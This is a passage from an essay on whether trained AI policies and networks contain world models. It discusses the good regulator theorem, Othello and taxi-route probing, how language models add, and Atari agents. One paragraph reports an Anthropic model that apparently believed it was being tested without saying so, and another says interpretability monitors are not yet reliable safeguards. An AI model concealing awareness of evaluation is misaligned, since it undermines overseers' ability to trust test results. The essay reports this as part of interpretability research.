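An altered task may also simply be harder than the original. Wu and colleagues asked models to name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, and the extra step leaves more room for mistakes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, some models failed because the changed text broke up into unfamiliar tokens, or because their own long reasoning distracted them from the problem. Claude's refusals also lowered its score, but they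 don't show how it solves problems.

A policy's specific mistakes can be more informative than its failure rate. A model that answers 82 to 35 + 47 in base nine is giving the base-ten answer, and one that still calls Jacob a knave is giving the answer to the earlier puzzle. Such mistakes show that the change did not affect the answer, but they don't show that the policy had stored it beforehand. Policies A and B made the same mistakes at the wall, though only A had stored its moves.

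## When a computation counts as a model of the task

A policy's successes and mistakes don't settle whether it has a model of its task, partly because people use the word "model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" can mean a predictor of how an environment changes, a video generator, a learned simulator, or a program that predicts observations and actions together.

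The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early account of inner models in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He used the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but works like the tides in essential respects. Craik suggested that a brain holds a small-scale model of the world and tries out actions on it before taking them. Philosophers such as William Ramsey and Paweł Gładziejewski have since written about structural representation, in which relations among the parts of an inner structure match relations among the things it stands for, and this match helps explain why actions succeed.

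### Four conditions

These ideas suggest four conditions for a part of a policy to be a model of its task:

1. Its states carry information about the state of the task.
2. Changes between its states mirror changes in the task, and the policy can make those changes without acting.
3. The policy uses it to choose what to do.
4. It serves several goals or questions.

All three grid policies carry information about the task. A turns the walker's position and goal into a place in its list, B compares the walker's column with the goal's, and C marks the walker's square on its map. Carrying information is a weak requirement, since a thermometer also carries information about temperature.

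Mirroring changes is harder. When the walker steps towards the goal's column, B's calculated difference shrinks by one, but only because B has read the new position. C searches from square to square on the map while the walker stands still, and each step on the map leads where a real step would.

It matters whether a policy uses its map. Suppose we give B a copy of C's map and search code, but B still chooses its moves with its original rule. The policy now contains an accurate map, but marking nine squares as blocked doesn't change its moves.

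Requiring several goals excludes structures that work for only one. A policy could store the number of steps from every square to the goal at column 8, row 3, and always move to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. Those numbers don't help it reach any other square. If the wall appears, 36 of the distances become wrong, whereas C's map needs nine changes. C's map serves all 100 goals and, with a little more code, could be used to answer other questions, such as whether any route avoids row 10. This condition is close to Evans's idea that one inner state should help to cause many answers.

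C meets all four conditions, while A and B meet only the first. Other policies could meet the conditions to a degree, for instance with a map that covers half the grid.

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem seems to show that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that a designer, and by extension a brain, must build such a model.

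Their setting has three variables. The system is in a random state S, the regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator sees S perfectly, and a set of probabilities P(R | S) describes how it responds to each state. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, as low as possible. The theorem then reads:

The simplest optimal regulator chooses its response by a function h, so that R = h(S).

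"Simplest" means without unnecessary randomness. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, it isn't optimal. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always giving the response that leads to the outcome with the higher overall probability. An optimal regulator therefore mixes responses to the same state only when they lead to the same outcome, so it could always give just one of them without changing the entropy.

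*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In one state, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome z₁ and one that leads to z₃. In the other two, it always gets z₁. The probability of z₁ is therefore 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always chooses the response that leads to z₁, that outcome is certain and the entropy is zero.

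A function from states to responses can be a table with one response per state. Policy A is such a table, so it would count as a model by this standard. A regulator that ignores the system would also count if the same response were best in every state. Harwood doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model, and Richens and colleagues make the same criticism. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F achieves low entropy, so low entropy isn't the same as good control.

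Conant and Ashby remark that "model" and "isomorphism" have so many possible definitions that one might make almost any claim true by adjusting them, including the claim in their own title. They also accept that some optimal regulators aren't models, but call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees only some data X, which may not fully reveal the system's state S, and tries to maximize expected utility. If two observations give the same probabilities for S, the same responses are best for both, so a regulator without unnecessary variation treats them alike. It therefore behaves as if it calculated P(S | X) and then threw X away. This result describes only the regulator's behaviour, which a lookup table could reproduce.

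In the second step, the data arrive in two stages. The regulator receives X and stores M, then receives Y and has to respond using only M and Y. Y determines which "game" the regulator is playing. Wentworth proves that M must hold the probabilities P(S | X), in some encoding, if the regulator responds optimally, M contains no more information than it needs to, and the possible games are varied enough. They are varied enough if, whenever two values of X give different probabilities for S, at least one game calls for different responses.

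Suppose the wall on the grid has a single gap, equally likely to be in any of the ten rows. A walker sees the wall in the morning and learns its start and goal in the afternoon. If every trip stays to the left of the wall, the walker doesn't need to remember anything. If trips can start and end anywhere, any two gap positions require different moves on some trip, so the walker has to remember the row, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If the walker saw the wall only blurrily and the trips are varied enough, it has to remember how likely each row is.

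The M in this result is much closer to a real model. It carries information about the task, the regulator's responses depend on it, and it is used in many games. But its structure doesn't have to match how the task changes. The walker could store the gap's row as an arbitrary code number and keep a complete table of moves for each of the ten numbers. Wentworth's theorem limits the size of what the regulator stores between the two stages, but not the size of the program that reads it.

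Wentworth wasn't sure the first, weaker result would hold for a regulator that minimizes entropy. A regulator that maximizes utility can find the best response to each observation separately. When it minimizes entropy, the best response to one observation depends on its responses to the others. For example, a room that is always hot on Mondays and always cold on Tuesdays is predictable on each day, but its temperatures over the week are spread out. Harwood (2025) proves in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold, even when the regulator has imperfect information and the outcome depends partly on chance. Harwood also says that this theorem, the original and Wentworth's first step are about behaviour, and imply nothing about a regulator's internal structure except that it must produce that behaviour. One commenter objected that an ordinary thermostat keeps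 a room at the right temperature without modeling anything.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, answer that sort of example by changing what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can then always interpret the agent's inner states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones to the same agent. Finding an interpretation that fits isn't very informative when observers have this much freedom. We can test an interpretation of policy C by marking a square as blocked and checking whether the routes through it change.

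### Agents that cope with change

Later theorems assume an agent that does well in many situations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision after seeing part of its environment. A causal model of the environment describes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what happens if someone changes one of them.

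For example, an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet. Left alone, the lawn is wet with probability p, which we don't know. We tell the agent that someone will hose the lawn with probability q, so that it is wet with probability q + (1 − q)p. An optimal agent switches to betting on "wet" when this probability passes one half. If we raise q gradually and the agent switches at q = 3/8, then p must be 1/5. We have learned p from the agent's bets without looking at the lawn.

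Richens and Everitt prove that the same approach works for whole networks of variables. In almost all decision tasks of this kind, an agent's optimal policies under every mixture of such local changes determine the causal model of all the variables that influence its payoff. If the agent's payoff is slightly below the best possible, its policies determine the model approximately, with errors proportional to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

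The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This excludes the grid walker, whose every move changes where it is.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues extend the approach to agents that act step by step. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent makes no random choices.

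A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and it may have a choice between sequences, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger, or do the living room first". The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, here three. An agent has a failure bound δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth,

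chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for finding the estimate. Suppose one square on the grid is slippery, so that a step right from it succeeds with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves the walker where it is. We want to recover this probability from the walker's choices. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways: it can move up first, then attempt the slippery step ten times and succeed at most k times, or move down first, then make the same ten attempts and succeed more than k times. The walker can't control how often it slips, so it can only choose the more likely option, and its first move shows which one it chose.

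| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | Down |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | Down |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Up |

As we raise k, an optimal walker switches from down to up at k = 8. Dividing 8 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8, and the true value is 0.75. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt involves two simple goals and the first move adds one. At this depth, the theorem bounds an optimal agent's error at 0.14. With 100 attempts, the walker switches at 75 and the bound is 0.04. Even an agent with δ = 1/2, whose chance of success may be as low as half the best possible, would have to switch at 7 or 8 in the ten-attempt version.

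The estimates are worst for rare events. Whether the step worked 1% or 5% of the time, an optimal walker would choose "at most k" from k = 0, so ten attempts would give an estimate of zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited foresight don't need to know about unlikely transitions.

The procedure fails completely for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the walker wants to be one square to the right at the next step, it moves right. We can infer that no other move is more likely to get it there, but moving right could work 75% of the time or 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract any limit on the probabilities from such choices, even if the agent is optimal, because the same choices would also be optimal in an environment where every action had the same effects, whatever their probabilities.

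The researchers also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals built from 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents that had seen 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those that had seen 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals. But they had built each agent to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. It doesn't show that agents built without a model develop one.

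An agent needs different knowledge under the two theorems. For example, a room's temperature affects its thermometer's reading, and the two usually change together. To pursue goals, an agent needs to know only how likely each combination of temperature and reading is after each action. If someone might warm the thermometer by hand, the agent also needs to know that the reading doesn't affect the temperature. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

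### Recoverable models and used models

The proof in *General agents contain world models* depends only on the agent's choices, so it also covers lookup tables. It therefore doesn't show that a capable agent has a model inside it the way policy C has a map, although the title could be read that way.

The procedure uses only a few of the goals of depth n. A table covering all of them would be impossible to build, because their number grows doubly exponentially with n. Suppose each of the four moves on the ten-by-ten grid either works or leaves the walker in place. There are 400 pairs of square and move. If each goal involves 100 attempts and k takes 100 values for each pair, there are 40,000 goals. For each goal, the table needs a first move and a later move for every square, which makes 8 million entries, or about 2 megabytes.

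We could recover the 75% for the slippery square from this table, because its entries switch from down to up at k = 75, but no part of the table represents that probability. As with Yudkowsky's multiplication table, the knowledge belonged to whoever filled in the entries. If the square became so slippery that the step worked only half the time, the table would need new first moves for 25 values of k at each of 100 starting squares, or 2,500 entries, while a policy with a model of the grid would need to change one number.

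We should therefore distinguish a recoverable model, which an outsider can calculate from a policy's behaviour, from a used model, which meets the four conditions. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a recoverable model. They write that the theorem doesn't show what the agent uses this model for, such as planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also note that the procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from what the agent assumes.

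A policy can also use a model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Policy C, for example, was still using an accurate map when it failed after someone swapped left and right. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss an agent's model if the agent plans badly, and that looking inside the agent may work better.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes the theorem further, citing it as proof that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model and calling world modeling a missing piece in the path to general agents. Richens and colleagues also think their result favors building agents with explicit models. There may be good reasons to do so, but the theorem alone doesn't provide one, because it holds for any sufficiently capable agent, whether or not it has an explicit model.

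*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem in three ways, one of which makes the thin sense of "contain" especially clear. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. At 1/2 the procedure fails, because an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss every time and reveal nothing.

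The second uses simpler goals with only two sequences to choose between, such as four successes in a row or one failure. If the walker prefers four successes to one failure, but prefers one failure to five successes, the probability of success must be between 0.72 and 0.76. For an optimal agent that doesn't choose at random, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

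The third extension covers agents that can't fully see their environment. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first move, such an agent can move at random and will eventually complete the required attempts without knowing it. It needs knowledge of the environment only to choose that first move. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that saw nothing useful could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

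To show that a policy uses a model, researchers have to look inside it, and usually change something there to see whether its actions change to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this approach can be circular, because researchers who assume that an agent will respond sensibly to a change in its model have more or less assumed that it has a causal model. An experiment can avoid this by testing for the response instead of assuming it. When we marked nine squares as blocked on the map we had given B, its moves stayed the same, so we could conclude that it wasn't using the map.

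## What has been found inside networks that predict sequences

Testing policy B's map was easy because we had built it in. With a trained network, researchers first have to find out whether it contains anything like a map. Much of this work uses networks that predict the next item in simple sequences, such as the moves of a game, because researchers know exactly what world the sequences come from.

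### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of arbitrary symbols, one for each square played, and learned to predict the next symbol without being given the rules or shown a board.

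On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another network without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all games. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified in an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of processing misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% in an untrained network.

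To test whether the network used this board, the researchers altered its activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network uses the board and eight moves are legal on the altered version, those should be its eight most probable moves. B's map would fail this test because B does not use it. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change in activity and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

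The linear probes had failed because they looked for black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc switches every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty never got above about 75%. This encoding also made the network's representation of the board easy to edit. Adding a fixed vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc, and it cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

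The network can also predict legal moves without first computing the whole board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that several circuits work in parallel.

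According to an interim analysis from 2024, the network probably computes the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be "if a player has just played A4, the opponent has discs on B4 and C4, and the player has a disc on D4, then B4 and C4 change colour". The analysis could not rule out a single compact procedure working alongside these rules.

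This collection of heuristics is compatible with the claim that the network has a model of the board, though people sometimes treat the two as rivals. The heuristics concern how the network fills in the board, while the editing experiments concern what it does with the board afterwards. Similarly, someone could draw policy C's map from a single survey or from hundreds of local rules of thumb, and C would search it in the same way. A board model built from many heuristics is more likely to have gaps, but it may be close to the best that this kind of network can do. An ordinary program would update the board move by move, up to 60 times in a row, and the network has only eight layers to compute it.

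*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the probing to several other language models and reported that they also learned the board layout.

### Taxi routes and detours

A network can predict legal moves in a game almost perfectly without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

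They therefore proposed two tests that use continuations longer than one move. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after one that it rejects after the other (distinction).

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was a list of the origin, the destination and every turn, such as "north" or "southwest". One network was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. Both predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers also tested Li and colleagues' Othello network and a second Othello network trained on championship games. For the detours in the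 table, they replaced the network's choice at some steps with the legal move to which it had assigned the lowest probability.

| Network trained on | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 66% | 6% |
| Taxi: random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0% | 27% | 70% | 1% |
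| Othello: random games | 98% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The shortest-route network could almost never recover from a detour. Its training rides averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one, and about a third of rides failed.

Networks trained on random sequences did much better in both domains, probably because random sequences include situations that expert players and efficient drivers avoid. These networks also had more training data. In Othello, one network was trained on 20 million random games and the other on about 112,000 championship games.

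Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each taxi network's routes. Whenever a route included an impossible turn, their procedure added a new street chosen to fit as many of the following turns as possible. Even the random-walk network's map was a confused mass of streets that pointed the wrong way or passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random mistakes inserted at the same rate as the network's, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

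### The map inside the taxi network

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk network and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the network's activity that the taxi was there. To test the streets, they added the activity pattern for one intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

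The network uses this map. The researchers changed the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection one turn from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that leads to the goal from the new position. When they added the pattern for a random intersection instead, it chose that turn in only 8% of cases.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a "compass", a pattern of activity that gives the direction of the goal. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant goals. The network therefore resembles a grid walker that heads towards the goal, as B does, and uses C's map only to determine which moves are possible. They report nothing that corresponds to C's search for a whole route.

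The network makes impossible turns mostly because it misidentifies the taxi's location. It stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activity. Late in a long ride, if the goal is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Long rides that are still far from the goal almost never occur in the training data. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

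When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides with no impossible turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in their detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Their explanation accounts for some of the failures, but the detour test still had a 28% failure rate.

The reply also doesn't work for the network trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, only 12.7% of its intersections were readable, and it encoded few of the streets, but it did have a working compass. It is therefore closer to policy B, which reaches its goal efficiently on an open grid but gets stuck at the wall. Even so, this network produced the best routes of all the taxi networks.

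### What a probe can show

A probe can successfully calculate a quantity from a network's activity even if the network has learned nothing. In an untrained network, probes correctly identify the contents of about three-quarters of the Othello squares, because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. The useful figure is therefore how much more accurate probes are on the trained network than on an untrained one.

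A probe may also calculate the board itself instead of finding it in the network. The moves determine the board, so a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from any record of the moves. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, but these can miss information that is there, as happened when linear probes were used to look for black and white. Different kinds of probe can also give different results for the same network. In the shortest-route network, a probe trained by Vafa and colleagues located the taxi 91% of the time, while Beckmann and colleagues' simpler method could reliably identify only about one intersection in eight.

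In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that probes, and even some causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard statistics of the time picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative. In the taxi experiment, researchers did something similar by comparing their edits with edits towards random intersections.

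Several quantities may be readable from the same activity, and probing doesn't show which of them the network uses. Intervening on the activity can show this, but usually only for the task the network was trained on. A map that works for one task might be useless for others, so the conditions for an internal model include being useful for several goals or questions.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks new tasks. Their method, called an inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalizes from a few examples. Despite its name, it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

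With Othello, for instance, the tester gives every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network further on a small sample of labeled games. The tester then looks at the labels the network gives to other games, and repeats the whole procedure with new random labels. There are two scores:

respecting state = chance that two inputs get the same label, if they lead to the same board

distinguishing state = 1 − chance that two inputs get the same label, if they lead to different boards

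Suppose two move orders that lead to the same board get the same label in 95 of 100 repetitions. That pair's score for respecting state is 0.95. If two different boards get the same label in 90 of 100 repetitions, their score for distinguishing state is 0.10, while independent random labels would give 0.5. A network that always output 0 would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it.

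In the main experiment, a transformer trained on simulated planets orbiting a sun accurately predicted their positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force of gravity on a planet at each point, but it predicted the force poorly elsewhere. When they searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

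The experiment is good evidence that the network hadn't learned Isaac Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but the network might still have a model of orbits. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from their geometry, decades before Newton explained them by a force. The planets in the simulation don't affect each other, so Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where each one goes. As with knowledge editing, some of the failure may also come from the method of further training.

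In Othello, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike. This is consistent with the editing experiments, because a network may use a detailed representation of the board to find legal moves and still rely on a coarser grouping when it learns a new task. The taxi network also combines detail with grouping, since it distinguishes intersections but represents those with the same legal turns similarly. Beckmann and colleagues also tracked a smaller network as it trained on random walks. It seems to have first grouped intersections by their legal turns and later learned to distinguish them, though much of the grouping remained.

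### How language models add

The board, the street map and the planets are all things a network could represent internally, but for arithmetic, researchers have mostly asked which procedure the network uses to get the answer. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 used one rule, which researchers could write out in full. Studies of large language models have given several different accounts of how they do ordinary addition.

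*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes networks that do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in a problem, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. One neuron raised the scores of "5", "005" and "05" the most, and the study classified it partly as a heuristic for results from 4 to 6. Each heuristic is too broad to determine the answer alone, but the right answer fits more of the active heuristics than any other and so gets the highest total score.

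In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found a method closer to the rule for modular addition. The models they studied represent a number by its position on several circles and its size on a line, and add by rotating. On a circle that repeats every 10, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180°. That is the position for 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95.

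*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced this same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The researchers split the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognizable, and followed how they affect one another. They found two paths that work at the same time:

1. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a rough total of about 92.
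2. On the other, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 supports answers that end in 5.
3. The paths then combine. The numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92.

The model has no separate step for carrying the one, because its rough total already accounts for the carry. An estimate within five of the right answer is enough. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, including carrying. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer in a single pass.

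The path for the last digit works like the small table of single-digit sums in Levesque's pamphlet, with at most a hundred entries that each apply to an unlimited number of sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of journal articles where the year could be calculated from the volume number. This feature easily passes Evans's test of one inner state behind many answers.

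The accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the line gives the rough size. A neuron that responds to one stretch of the line would look like a narrow rule if studied alone. But the accounts suggest different failures on unfamiliar sums, since rotation works the same way for all numbers, while separate rules for particular ranges can have gaps. None of the accounts involves a stored answer for 36 + 59, so all of them describe a network that computes the sum.

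### How tidy networks are inside

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce an untidy inner structure even when the output is right. The researchers compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Website visitors had bred some of them over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. The researchers then trained others in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

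The outputs were almost identical, but the networks were very different inside. In one that people had bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In its trained counterpart, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts of the picture at once. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it builds one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, out of several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it limits how well these models generalize and learn new things.

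These networks illustrate Block's claim that different processes can produce identical behaviour. They are weaker evidence about language models, because being easy to adapt doesn't help a network that has to draw only one picture, whereas a language model has to use the same weights for a huge variety of texts.

Cammarata is much more optimistic in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an influential early image network. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The essay's working hypothesis is that most neurons are also easy to interpret in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, a network could still be fractured, because several easily interpreted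 neurons might duplicate one another's work.

Nobody yet has a complete account of how a large model works. The method used to explain how a model adds 36 and 59 gave its developers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to obtain, and has shifted from that goal to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

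One of the newer methods translates a model's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. Training gives a higher reward when the rebuilt pattern is closer to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and then checked those cases by other means.

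These descriptions need the same checks as probes do. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activity, but they may still be false or describe something the model doesn't use. Lindsey's team already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

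## What has been found in policies trained to act

The networks in the previous section mostly continued sequences that other players or drivers could have produced. A policy trained to act has the added difficulty that its own actions determine which situations it faces next, so one mistake can lead it into situations its training never covered. Memorized actions are therefore enough only if the same situations recur.

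### Atari games that never vary

Researchers have long trained agents on Atari 2600 games through software called the Arcade Learning Environment. In its original version, each game began in the same state, and the same joystick inputs always had the same result. An agent could therefore score highly by memorizing a good sequence of inputs.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested the Brute, an algorithm built to memorize. It stores each history of play it has tried as a branch of a tree, with the points earned. It then follows the best branch found so far, occasionally trying a random input to look for a better branch. The histories include the screens, but in a game without chance the inputs already determine the screens, so the Brute would play just as well without them. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method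 of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions". At every time step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous input instead of carrying out the new one. The table compares the Brute's average scores with those of DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to choose inputs based on the screen image.

| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, sticky | DQN, no repeats | DQN, sticky |
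|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. If a plan calls for a different input at each of 100 time steps, the chance that the game carries out all of them on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion. Starting each game after a random pause is a weaker test, because the game is still deterministic after the pause and methods like the Brute still do well. *Dopamine* (2018), a framework for this kind of research, turns sticky actions on by default.

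The Brute is hard to classify as storing or modeling because its model of the task is itself a lookup table. Its tree records what followed each input, and the algorithm works backwards through that record to choose what to do, which is a kind of planning. But each history has a separate entry, so what the Brute learns on one branch doesn't help on another, even if both lead to the same screen.

Sticky actions change how a game unfolds but leave its levels the same. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on a fixed set of levels of a platform game overfitted to those levels, even when the set was surprisingly large. An agent can respond to the screen at every step and still depend on details of the levels it was trained on.

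### Robots that replay demonstrations

Robots often learn by imitating people. Diffusion policies, a popular kind of network for this, start from random numbers and remove the noise step by step, guided by camera images, until the numbers form a short sequence of movements. These networks typically have over 100 million parameters and learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they work as lookup tables, finding the training image most like the current view and recalling the movements that went with it. Something like this might be expected on mathematical grounds, because a diffusion model that learned a finite training set perfectly would only reproduce that set (*Behavioral Denoising*, 2026).

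He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, with one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions. They measured how closely its movements followed a demonstration with this score:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest demonstration / distance between the two closest demonstrations)

If the arm passes 1 cm from one demonstrated path and the next closest path is 10 cm from that one, the score is 0.9. A movement halfway between the two would score 0.5.

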